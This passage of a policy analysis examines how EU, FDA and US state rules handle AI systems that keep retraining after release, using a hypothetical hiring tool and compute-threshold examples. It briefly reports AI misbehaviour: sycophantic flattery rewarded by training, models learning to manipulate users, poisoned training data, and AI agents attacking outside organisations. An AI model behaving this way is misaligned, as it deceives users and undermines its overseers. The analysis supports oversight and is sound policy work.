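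The criteria are reasonable, but the word "significantly" leaves the hardest decision open. A provider that retrains every month needs to know whether a fall of one percentage point in accuracy is significant, and which version to measure it from. CERRE prefers to treat routine updates as outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series. CERRE says these members are not responsible for the paper's contents, but the preference suits companies that update their products often.

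### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, the maker of an authorised medical device generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each.

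The FDA explained what it expects from AI devices in non-binding guidance that it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The guidance divides a plan into three parts.

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make and how each would affect the device's performance. It also states whether people or software will implement them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or copies will adapt to local conditions.
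2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker sets out how it will collect and manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The protocol contains acceptance criteria that the new version must meet.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers how the changes would affect one another and what they would do in combination.

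The guidance calls for a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate, all within the device's intended use. If a new version fails the acceptance criteria, the maker can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself usually requires another submission.

Section 515C also contains a safeguard against gradual drift. Makers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called a predicate. If a maker has changed a device under its plan, only the version that the FDA originally authorised can serve as a predicate. This is a little like the frozen reference model in reinforcement learning, because a new application can't use a product that has already drifted as its baseline. But the safeguard applies only to new applications, so a maker's routine updates have a fixed baseline only if its protocol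 provides one.

The number of devices with a plan is uncertain. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025 but didn't show which had plans, so counting them would require checking the individual records.

There is also little evidence that the FDA has applied the scheme to the kind of learning discussed here. In 2019 the agency observed that the AI devices it had authorised by then typically had locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until the maker changes them. The guidance allows for automatic updates, but no authorised device is publicly known to retrain itself during patient care. In October 2023 the FDA said it had authorised no device that used generative AI or a large language model, though that may have changed since. Even so, plans for updating an image classifier are limited evidence that the approach would work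 for a language model with open-ended outputs.

### A hiring tool that learns from recruiters

A hypothetical vendor adapts a language model to read CVs. For each job, the tool scores the applicants and writes a short justification for each score. Recruiters review the highest-scoring applicants, and every month the vendor uses reinforcement learning to train the model to favour applicants like those they invited to interview. The FDA has no role in hiring, but its three-part plan can be applied to this tool.

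The tool would be high-risk under EU law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the draft guidelines, a system that scores CVs for suitability can be high-risk even when a human recruiter makes the final decision. The Act has an exception for systems that perform only preparatory tasks, but it never covers systems that profile people, and scoring individual applicants would normally count as profiling.

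The vendor would carry out the conformity assessment itself, because Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for employment systems, which doesn't involve a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products). A device maker, by contrast, would need the FDA to authorise its plan.

The monthly training creates the kind of feedback loop that Article 15(4) covers. Suppose women make up half of the applicants but 40% of the shortlist. If recruiters invite shortlisted men and women at the same rate, women receive 40% of the invitations. Training then rewards the model for a pattern that its shortlist helped create, and includes no data on how recruiters would have responded to the women it left out.

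Suppose recruiters also slightly favour men, so that the odds of an invitation going to a woman are 5% lower than women's share of the shortlist would imply. If each month's shortlist reproduces the previous month's invitations, women's share falls from 40% to about 29% after ten updates. A real model wouldn't copy invitations so exactly, but a small bias could still compound. One remedy is to show recruiters some randomly chosen applicants without their scores, which gives the model evidence about people it would otherwise reject.

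A good plan could set the following in advance:

- **Data sources.** The vendor could limit training to recruiters' decisions on the same types of job, specify the share of randomly chosen applicants, and exclude employers with too few decisions to be informative.
- **The reward.** The plan could define what earns a reward and treat any new signal, such as how quickly recruiters accept a recommendation, as a change outside the range.
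- **Performance.** Each version would have to meet minimum scores on a fixed set of past applications, including some that experts had judged without seeing the tool's ranking.
- **Subgroup limits.** The plan could require that women's shortlisting rate never fall below, say, 85% of men's, with similar limits for other groups.
- **Rollback.** The vendor would keep the version it originally assessed, name the results that trigger its return, and set a deadline for restoring it.

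The subgroup limit needs more detail because small samples give imprecise ratios. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications in a month, half of them from women, and the tool shortlists 30% of men and 25.5% of women. The ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.04. A month of live data therefore can't distinguish a tool that treats both groups equally from one well below the limit. On a stored test set of 20,000 applications, the interval narrows to between 0.81 and 0.89. For a minority that makes up 2% of that set, the interval is still about 0.72 to 1.01.

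The plan should therefore state how much data each test needs and what happens if the result is inconclusive. It should also require providers to compare every version with the one originally assessed, not just with the previous month's. Measuring results by ethnicity requires sensitive data, which the amended Act lets providers process when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Several of CERRE's examples concern a similar tool that was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The table adapts them to the hypothetical vendor and adds how an FDA-style plan would probably treat each change.

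| Change to the hiring tool | EU AI Act | FDA-style plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on the same kind of data, with results inside the limits | Not substantial if planned and assessed | Covered |
| The same retraining, but one group's results breach a limit | Outside the plan, and probably substantial if released | Fails the protocol, so the vendor can't release it |
| An employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear unless the assessment covered that setting | Covered only if the plan describes the permitted settings |
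| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the assessment anticipated it | New submission unless the plan describes and tests it |
| The employer uses the tool for all its jobs | Unclear | Depends on the intended use that the regulator authorised |
| The employer adds staff data and video analysis and uses the tool for promotions | Probably substantial | New submission |

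Replacing the language model is especially difficult if another company supplies it and keeps training it, because the vendor can't plan changes that it doesn't control. The vendor could insist on a fixed version, and Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. The model developer has separate duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but those don't amount to a conformity assessment of a hiring tool.

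CERRE also finds it unclear whether an A/B test on real applicants counts as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act allows testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but requires a testing plan, registration and informed consent. Meeting these requirements would be hard every month and impossible every five hours. CERRE warns against strict limits on such tests because the tests help providers find problems before wider release. This argument is stronger for a writing assistant than for a hiring tool, because an applicant rejected by a bad test version may miss out on a job.

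### Behaviour that nobody listed

A plan can limit only what its author thought to measure. For example, if recruiters invite more applicants when the hiring tool's justifications sound confident, training can reward the model for writing persuasively even when its assessment of the applicant is poor. This would be similar to GPT-4o's flattery. The model's ranking might then look more accurate on every planned test, because recruiters would agree with it more often.

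The model could also come to favour CVs written in its own style, which would help applicants who used a similar AI model to write them. Or it could learn to treat an unusual employment gap as a sign of something recruiters dislike. The habit with employment gaps might eventually show up in the subgroup figures if it mainly affected a group that the vendor measured, but the bias towards the model's own style might not show up at all.

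In principle, EU law covers these behaviours. If persuasive justifications made recruiters rely on the tool too readily, they could affect its compliance with the requirement for effective human oversight. Since the initial assessment didn't foresee this, the change would be a substantial modification and require a new assessment. But the vendor doesn't know about the change that triggers this duty, so the tool would keep running until somebody noticed.

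A vendor can reduce this risk by limiting how far each version may diverge from the one it originally assessed, using the KL divergence or a similar measure. Such a limit restricts new habits even if nobody has named them. However, it restricts harmless changes in wording much as it restricts harmful changes, and an average can hide harm to a few users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. People would still need to examine samples of the tool's work without a fixed checklist, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o.

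The vendor can't list everything the tool might learn, but it can decide beforehand which data the tool learns from, how far it may change and when it must stop. Afdideh and colleagues' view that open-ended learning exceeds anything a developer could specify in advance therefore seems right about behaviour but too pessimistic about limits.

### An approved update that weakens other systems

Even a planned update that improves a system can cause harm elsewhere. CERRE illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment, and they share results through the hospital's information system.

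Before surgery, System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients for deterioration after surgery. It makes its alarms less sensitive for patients A classed as low-risk, to reduce false alarms. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But a high score from System A now means something slightly different. Systems B and C may therefore receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and System C could get worse even though nobody has changed it.

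In an invented example, the old version of System A overestimated the risk for elderly patients, and the update moves 300 of them from the high-risk class to the low-risk class. Thirty of them later deteriorate. System C detects 90% of such cases with the tight thresholds it uses for high-risk patients, but only 70% with the loose thresholds it uses for low-risk patients. It would therefore have caught 27 of the 30 cases before the update, but would catch only 21 after it. System A's overestimates had kept these patients under the tight thresholds, so correcting them leads to six more missed cases. System A can therefore pass every test in its own plan while patients become less safe.

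It isn't clear who should prevent this. The vendor of System A may not know which other products use its scores, the other vendors may not know about the update, and the hospital may lack the expertise to test the combination. Article 72 of the AI Act requires post-market monitoring to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. This analysis could reveal the problem after the update. An FDA impact assessment focuses on the maker's own device, so it might miss an effect on another company's product.

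A better plan for System A would cover its users' systems as well. The vendor could announce each update in advance, publish how the distribution of scores will change, and let the hospital run old patient records through the whole chain of systems. It could also keep supplying scores on the old scale until the other vendors had adjusted their products. Elderly patients would wait a little longer for the update's benefits, but the delay seems justified when another system's alarms depend on the scores.

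### Could a plan permit everything?

CERRE notes that providers have a "strategic choice" about how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider could exploit this by writing a plan so broad that no later change falls outside it. For instance, the hiring vendor might state that its model "will adapt to customer feedback to improve the quality of recommendations".

That sentence shouldn't satisfy the Act. It names a goal but doesn't specify any change to the system or its performance, or any measures to keep the system compliant. A broad plan also wouldn't excuse the vendor from the Act's other requirements. If the retrained tool discriminated against applicants, the vendor would have to correct it even if the plan allowed the update. CERRE also reads the exception as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment.

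A broad plan should also be hard to justify. A vendor that wants permission to use any language model would need evidence that the tool would still comply whichever model it chose. Promising to test each new model later isn't the same as having assessed the change, although a sufficiently detailed test protocol might come close. Under the FDA scheme, the vendor can't easily avoid providing this evidence, because a reviewer can refuse a plan whose changes are too vague to verify.

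In the EU, the weakness is enforcement. For most of the Act's listed uses, including employment, the provider writes the plan, assesses it and decides whether later changes fall within it. An authority can demand the documentation, but it may have no reason to do so until something goes wrong. Certificates issued by notified bodies expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, which forces a periodic review, but a provider that assesses itself has no such certificate to renew.

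The objection is therefore a strong prediction about self-assessed systems, even though it is a weak interpretation of the law. A vendor with an excessively broad plan would probably be breaking the rules, but it might do so for years before an outsider read the plan. The objection is weaker for medical devices, because the FDA reviews plans in the United States and European device law often requires assessment by a notified body.

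If every plan were very narrow, providers might put off useful corrections, including corrections for bias, to avoid another assessment. Reassessment may be less of a burden than companies fear, because the EU's general guidance on product rules doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification hasn't affected. Still, nobody could complete even a reduced assessment for each version in a fast loop.

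CERRE's most useful proposal is a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. CERRE presents this as a possible backstop and warns about the added burden. For a system that keeps learning by reinforcement, the check seems close to essential, and the burden would be modest if the provider had kept the original version and its tests. The check should compare the current system with the version that was assessed, both at fixed intervals and after a set number of updates, because some systems change far more often than others.

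Article 43(6) also lets the Commission require notified bodies, rather than providers, to assess systems for employment and most other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough qualified bodies exist. Requiring this for every hiring tool would probably overwhelm those bodies. A narrower rule could require outside approval only when a provider relies on the exception for continued learning. The provider would have to show the outside assessor which changes its plan rules out. Providers of fixed systems could still assess themselves.

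## EU rules for general-purpose models: when further training makes a new model

The vendor of a hiring tool can list its planned changes because the tool has one purpose. General-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for most foundation models, have no single purpose to be assessed against, so the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for them. Instead, their providers have continuing duties. Every provider must document its model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft and attack.

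All these duties apply to "a model", so how they apply to a retrained version depends on whether it counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission decides this. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

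### One model from pretraining onwards

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or pays someone else to do, counts as work on the same model, both before and after release. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o therefore didn't create five new models. A loop that ships 1,750 versions a year wouldn't create new models either, as long as the same company pretrained the model and kept training it.

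The provider's duties continue for as long as it keeps developing the model. It must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. This partly closes a gap that Kwon and Casper found in the rules on internal models, because a model that the public already uses is past the research stage that the Act exempts. Reinforcement learning that continues after release therefore seems to fall within the regulated lifecycle.

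The drawback is that no update by itself requires the provider to repeat any duty tied to placing a model on the market. Such a duty arises only once, because placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Even two generations of a chatbot with different names could legally be one model if the developer trained both from the same pretraining run.

The transition rules slightly favour retraining an old model over releasing a new one. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission says this extension covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A company that released a model in July 2025 could apparently retrain it on users' reactions for two years before the duties applied to it, while a competitor that released a similar model a month later had to comply from the start.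 Few frontier developers keep a model in service that long, however. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after 21 months.

### What counts towards the 10^25 threshold

The Act measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it has systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

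The guidelines suggest that reinforcement learning after release counts towards the compute threshold, although one of the Act's recitals describes this compute as work to enhance a model "prior to deployment", which could be read as excluding it. The guidelines tell providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle so that they notice if the total crosses it, which would make little sense if counting stopped at release.

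In reinforcement learning, the compute used to update the weights counts, and the compute used to generate the answers the model learns from almost certainly does too. The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name, but they require a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 to count the compute for all 100. Compute used to train a separate reward model or run evaluations doesn't count.

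Generating answers can account for most of the compute counted. Generating a token takes roughly a third of the compute needed to train on it, so generation adds about a third to the count for a developer that trains on every answer. A developer that trains on only one answer in ten uses over three times as much compute for generation as for training. When a model keeps learning from live use, the same answers also serve customers, and the guidelines don't explain whether the compute used to generate them counts once the provider trains on the transcripts. It probably shouldn't count in full, since the provider would have used it anyway.

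The largest commercial models are presumably far above 10^25 already, so further training doesn't change their status. The count matters more for a mid-sized model that a provider keeps improving. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities. If the Commission accepts this, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. An exempted model that keeps learning could therefore lose its exemption if its capabilities improve.

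### The one-third rule for downstream modifiers

Different rules apply when a company retrains someone else's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The Commission treats the company, called a downstream modifier, as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

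A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't reasonably find out or make an estimate, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold:

- For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. (The Commission uses 10^23 as its rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all.)

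It can also be unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer tunes a model through the developer's service. The Commission decides case by case and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the developer keeps the weights, it may remain responsible for the tuned version.

In an invented example, a base model took 3×10^24 FLOP to train and doesn't have systemic risk. Another company retrains it in a continuous loop, spending 10^21 FLOP on weight updates in each five-hour cycle. A third of the original compute is 10^24 FLOP, which the loop reaches after 1,000 cycles, or about 208 days. The table shows how much the result depends on who runs the loop and how they count.

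| Who runs the loop | Threshold | Cycles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company that knows the original compute and adds its updates together | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 208 days |
| The same company, if it can't find out or estimate the original compute | 3.3×10^22 FLOP | 34 | 7 days |
| The same company, if each update counts separately | 10^24 FLOP per update | Never reached | Never |
| The original developer, before the model is presumed to have systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP in total | 7,000 | 4 years |

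The figure in the last row would fall to about three years if the developer trained on every answer the model generated, because the compute used to generate answers counts toward the 10^25 test. For a model without systemic risk, only the compute that directly updates the weights counts toward the one-third test. The same training loop therefore has a different compute total under each test.

In the second row, a modifier that doesn't know the original figure has to use the fallback and crosses the threshold 30 times sooner than one that does. A developer that keeps the figure secret can therefore cause its customers to take on duties. In practice, a modifier could often estimate the figure from the model's size and the amount of training data. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%, though an error of that size in the base model's figure could put the first row's crossing date anywhere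 between day 146 and day 271.

Becoming a provider is not very burdensome in this example, because the European Commission limits a modifier's duties to the modification. The modifier would document only the retraining and the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

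### Do successive updates add up?

The guidelines contain no rule on adding up the compute used in successive modifications. They refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. A company running the hypothetical loop could argue that it makes a separate modification every five hours, each using a thousandth of the threshold. On that reading, it would never become a provider, however long the loop ran.

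Some passages in the guidelines support adding up the compute from successive rounds of training. The Commission justifies the threshold by the amount of change it expects in the resulting model, and training in stages doesn't make that change smaller. When a developer builds on existing weights, the guidelines include the compute used to produce those weights in the new model's cumulative total. They also treat the original provider's later work as one continuous process, so it would be strange to count a modifier's work as a new modification each time the modifier saves a checkpoint.

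The strongest argument against adding up years of small changes is that the Commission aims to leave most modifiers alone, and says in its published answers to common questions that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Adding up the changes could catch companies that only keep a product current, such as one that retrains a customer-service model every month. But that company would become a provider only if its retraining added up to a third of the original training compute, which is a great deal for routine maintenance.

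Adding the updates together is the better reading, because otherwise the duty would depend on how often a company saved the model, which the company controls. The Commission should confirm this reading and specify that the count runs from the model the company started with. If a modifier could treat each release as a new "original", it could keep restarting the count, much as a developer can weaken the penalty for drift by resetting the reference model.

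### Compute is a weak measure of behaviour

The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but chose it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. Its threshold is relative because changing a large model takes more compute than making a similar change to a small one. The threshold is reasonable for a company that continues pretraining on a huge new dataset, but it works less well for reinforcement learning, which can change a model's behavior with little data.

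In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a small Llama model learned to manipulate simulated users through further training that probably used far less compute than the Commission's one-third threshold. Meta says it trained the Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula of six operations per parameter per token, the eight-billion-parameter version took about 7×10^23 FLOP. If each of the roughly 128,000 conversations in the experiments ran to 2,000 tokens, training on all of them once would take about 10^19 FLOP, some 20,000 times less than the threshold.

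Compute can also rise while behaviour hardly changes. In the curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted, each additional GPU-hour brings less improvement as a run approaches its performance ceiling. A training loop could therefore make its important changes in the first week and cross the compute threshold later, when the model is barely changing.

Heavy use of compute in further training is a fairly good sign that a model has changed, but low use doesn't reliably show that it hasn't. Under the guidelines, the one-third threshold is only "indicative" and the underlying test is significant change, so the Commission could in theory treat a company as a provider after a small but dangerous modification. But in its published answers, the Commission describes the threshold more like a fixed rule, and a company below it has little reason to investigate whether its model has changed significantly.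 A trigger based on test results would track behaviour more directly, though companies would find it harder to calculate and easier to dispute.

### What the Code of Practice asks for after an update

For models with systemic risk, the Commission also relies on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than compute and sets out how a provider can meet its safety duties. The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it wouldn't cover the model in the invented example.

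The chapter has two levels of checking. Throughout the model's lifecycle, a signatory runs lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies. It can define these by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used to answer questions, or what the model can access and do. A company that updates its model often might test for dangerous capabilities once a week and after every 10^22 FLOP of training.

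In the full process, the company must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess. Signatories must complete the process before placing the model on the market and again under certain conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these later occasions as significant updates. The company can reuse earlier work that still applies.

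The Code links these later assessments to the Model Report. In this report, a signatory explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities or propensities caused by further post-training, new tools or more compute at the time of use. Other examples are serious incidents and better evaluation methods that expose weaknesses in the old tests. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

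The word "propensities" extends the rules to what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. Training with a reward that made a model more deceptive could therefore require a new assessment, even if it used little compute and left every capability score unchanged.

Still, the company decides whether a change is material, and a company running a fast loop would have to treat nearly every update as immaterial. As a backstop, the Code requires signatories to send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. This resembles CERRE's proposed periodic check for high-risk systems. These reports would eventually reveal slow drift, but a company using a five-hour loop can release about 876 versions in six months.

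It is also unclear whether following the Code would have caught GPT-4o's flattery. The Code always requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Flattery doesn't fit any of these well, although a provider could identify it separately as a risk to public health. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and nothing in the Code would clearly have required it to write one.

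### Similarly safe models

The Code normally requires independent external evaluators, as well as the developer, to test a model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a signatory can skip the external testing if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already met the Code's requirements. The signatory must compare the two models' benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture, and a company usually has enough information to do this only for its own models. A signatory can also claim an exemption if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

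The exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on near-copies, and it requires companies to compare a new version with an assessed model, not just the latest release. This limits gradual drift only if a company can't use one exempted version as the reference for the next. Benchmarks also may not reliably show whether models are similar after reinforcement learning, since Williams and colleagues found that standard tests often missed harmful behavior.

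The rule doesn't fit well with the Commission's view of the lifecycle, because "similarly safe" compares one model with another, and retraining by the same provider doesn't create another model. A company would presumably compare versions anyway, but the AI Office should confirm that the company must compare a new version with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

### Monitoring and incident deadlines

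After release, signatories must gather evidence on whether the model's risks remain acceptable. The Code suggests user feedback, channels for reporting incidents, bug bounties, public leaderboards and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model for this purpose, again with an exception for similarly safe models. A company that trains on user reactions already collects much of this information, but it may mistakenly treat the data only as a reward signal, as OpenAI did when it took the popularity of GPT-4o's update as a good sign.

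The Code sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

If the incident continues, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

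A company can be late to learn that its own model was involved in an incident. OpenAI didn't link the Hugging Face attack to its agents until 20 July, so a five-day deadline starting then would have expired on about 25 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the public learned of them.

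According to the Code, evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, so signatories need to record relevant information beforehand. If a model is still learning by reinforcement, those records should include old checkpoints.

### Improvements outside the model

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that rules focused on models are becoming less effective because more progress comes from outside the models. They call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three main sources.

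Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model answers. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that combines many attempts. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts and software built around the model. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data.

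None of these requires any training compute. A company could turn an ordinary model into a much more capable hacking agent without approaching the one-third threshold, which counts only training compute. The AI Act may still regulate the agent as an AI system, but the company wouldn't have the safety duties of a model provider.

The criticism applies less to the Code, which tells signatories to consider the software around the model and the compute available when people use it, as far as they can reasonably foresee both. The Code also lists new tools and additional compute as possible reasons to update a Model Report. But the original developer can't foresee every product its customers will build, which is Goemans and colleagues' main point.

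They discuss continual learning separately, as a problem that may grow. A model that was safe at release could become unsafe if malicious users poison its training data or if new training erases earlier safety training. Both change the model's weights, so this is not really a gain outside the model. Rules about models could cover it if they required new tests when behaviour changed, but they can't easily cover a customer's private software.

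One objection is that the base model still limits what any system built on it can do. Big Sleep and similar demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so on this view the model's developer is still the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues agree that model-level rules should stay, but argue that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous capabilities without a frontier model. They propose adding duties for companies that build unusually capable systems and for organisations that develop AI, duties covering the delegation of tasks to agents, and possibly duties for cloud providers.

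Some of these proposals look difficult, because monitoring customers' cloud use raises serious privacy problems and regulators would struggle to tell the few important systems from the many ordinary ones. Google DeepMind would also benefit from sharing responsibility with its customers. Even so, the argument is persuasive for companies that both retrain a model and build an agent around it. Their retraining may fall far below the one-third threshold while the combined product behaves very differently from anything the original developer tested.

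### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign still have legal duties and must show in some other way that they comply. According to the guidelines, they may also receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models after release.

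The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, order a model withdrawn and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

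The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48 links the figure of 30 companies to safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account links it to copyright and transparency.

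In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had asked about the summer's attacks on outside organisations and had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It isn't clear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

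Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, whereas the Commission starts the lifecycle at pretraining. A developer could argue that a model that hurt someone during testing wasn't yet regulated. That argument would be much weaker for a model already on the market that its provider was still training.

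By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the new questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the resulting changes to safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used its new powers to evaluate a model, withdraw one or fine a provider.

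Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the guidelines provide for a staged approach. But in an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, several civil-society groups call on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

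That capacity would be especially valuable for ongoing reinforcement learning, where only the provider knows how many updates it has made and how much compute they used. The AI Office could start by using its existing power to request information, asking each provider to list the versions released since the last full assessment, the compute used for each, and how each version's test results compare with those of the assessed version. A provider that couldn't produce this list would have trouble showing that it had continuously assessed the model's risks.

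## State laws on frontier developers in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that rely on developers of the most advanced models to write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them. Much of the wording in these laws is identical. The EU relies less on developers. Its AI Office can demand a provider's records and, if necessary, order a model off the market.

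California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 leaves out several of that bill's stricter parts, including annual outside audits and safety procedures before training.

New York softened its RAISE Act before it took effect. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The final version caps them at $1 million and $3 million. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the act applies from 1 January 2027. On 6 July, Illinois enacted SB 315, which goes further than the other two state laws by requiring independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

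### Which models and companies the laws cover

All three laws cover foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. Reinforcement learning after release therefore counts toward the threshold, a point the EU's guidelines only imply. None of the three laws specifies whether the compute used to generate answers for training also counts.

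Updates after release can turn a model into a frontier model. If a developer uses 9.5×10^25 operations before release and 10^23 for each weekly update, the total would cross the threshold after about 50 updates. The next version would be a frontier model even though it barely differed from the one before. The developer might have been a frontier developer all along, because California and New York also count computing power that a developer "intends to use".

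It is harder to tell whether a company that retrains someone else's model is a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer is apparently one that has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. If a company uses 3×10^25 operations to retrain a model that took another developer 8×10^25, the combined compute makes the result a frontier model, but perhaps neither company is its frontier developer. Illinois words its definition differently and leaves the question more open. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under the New York act.

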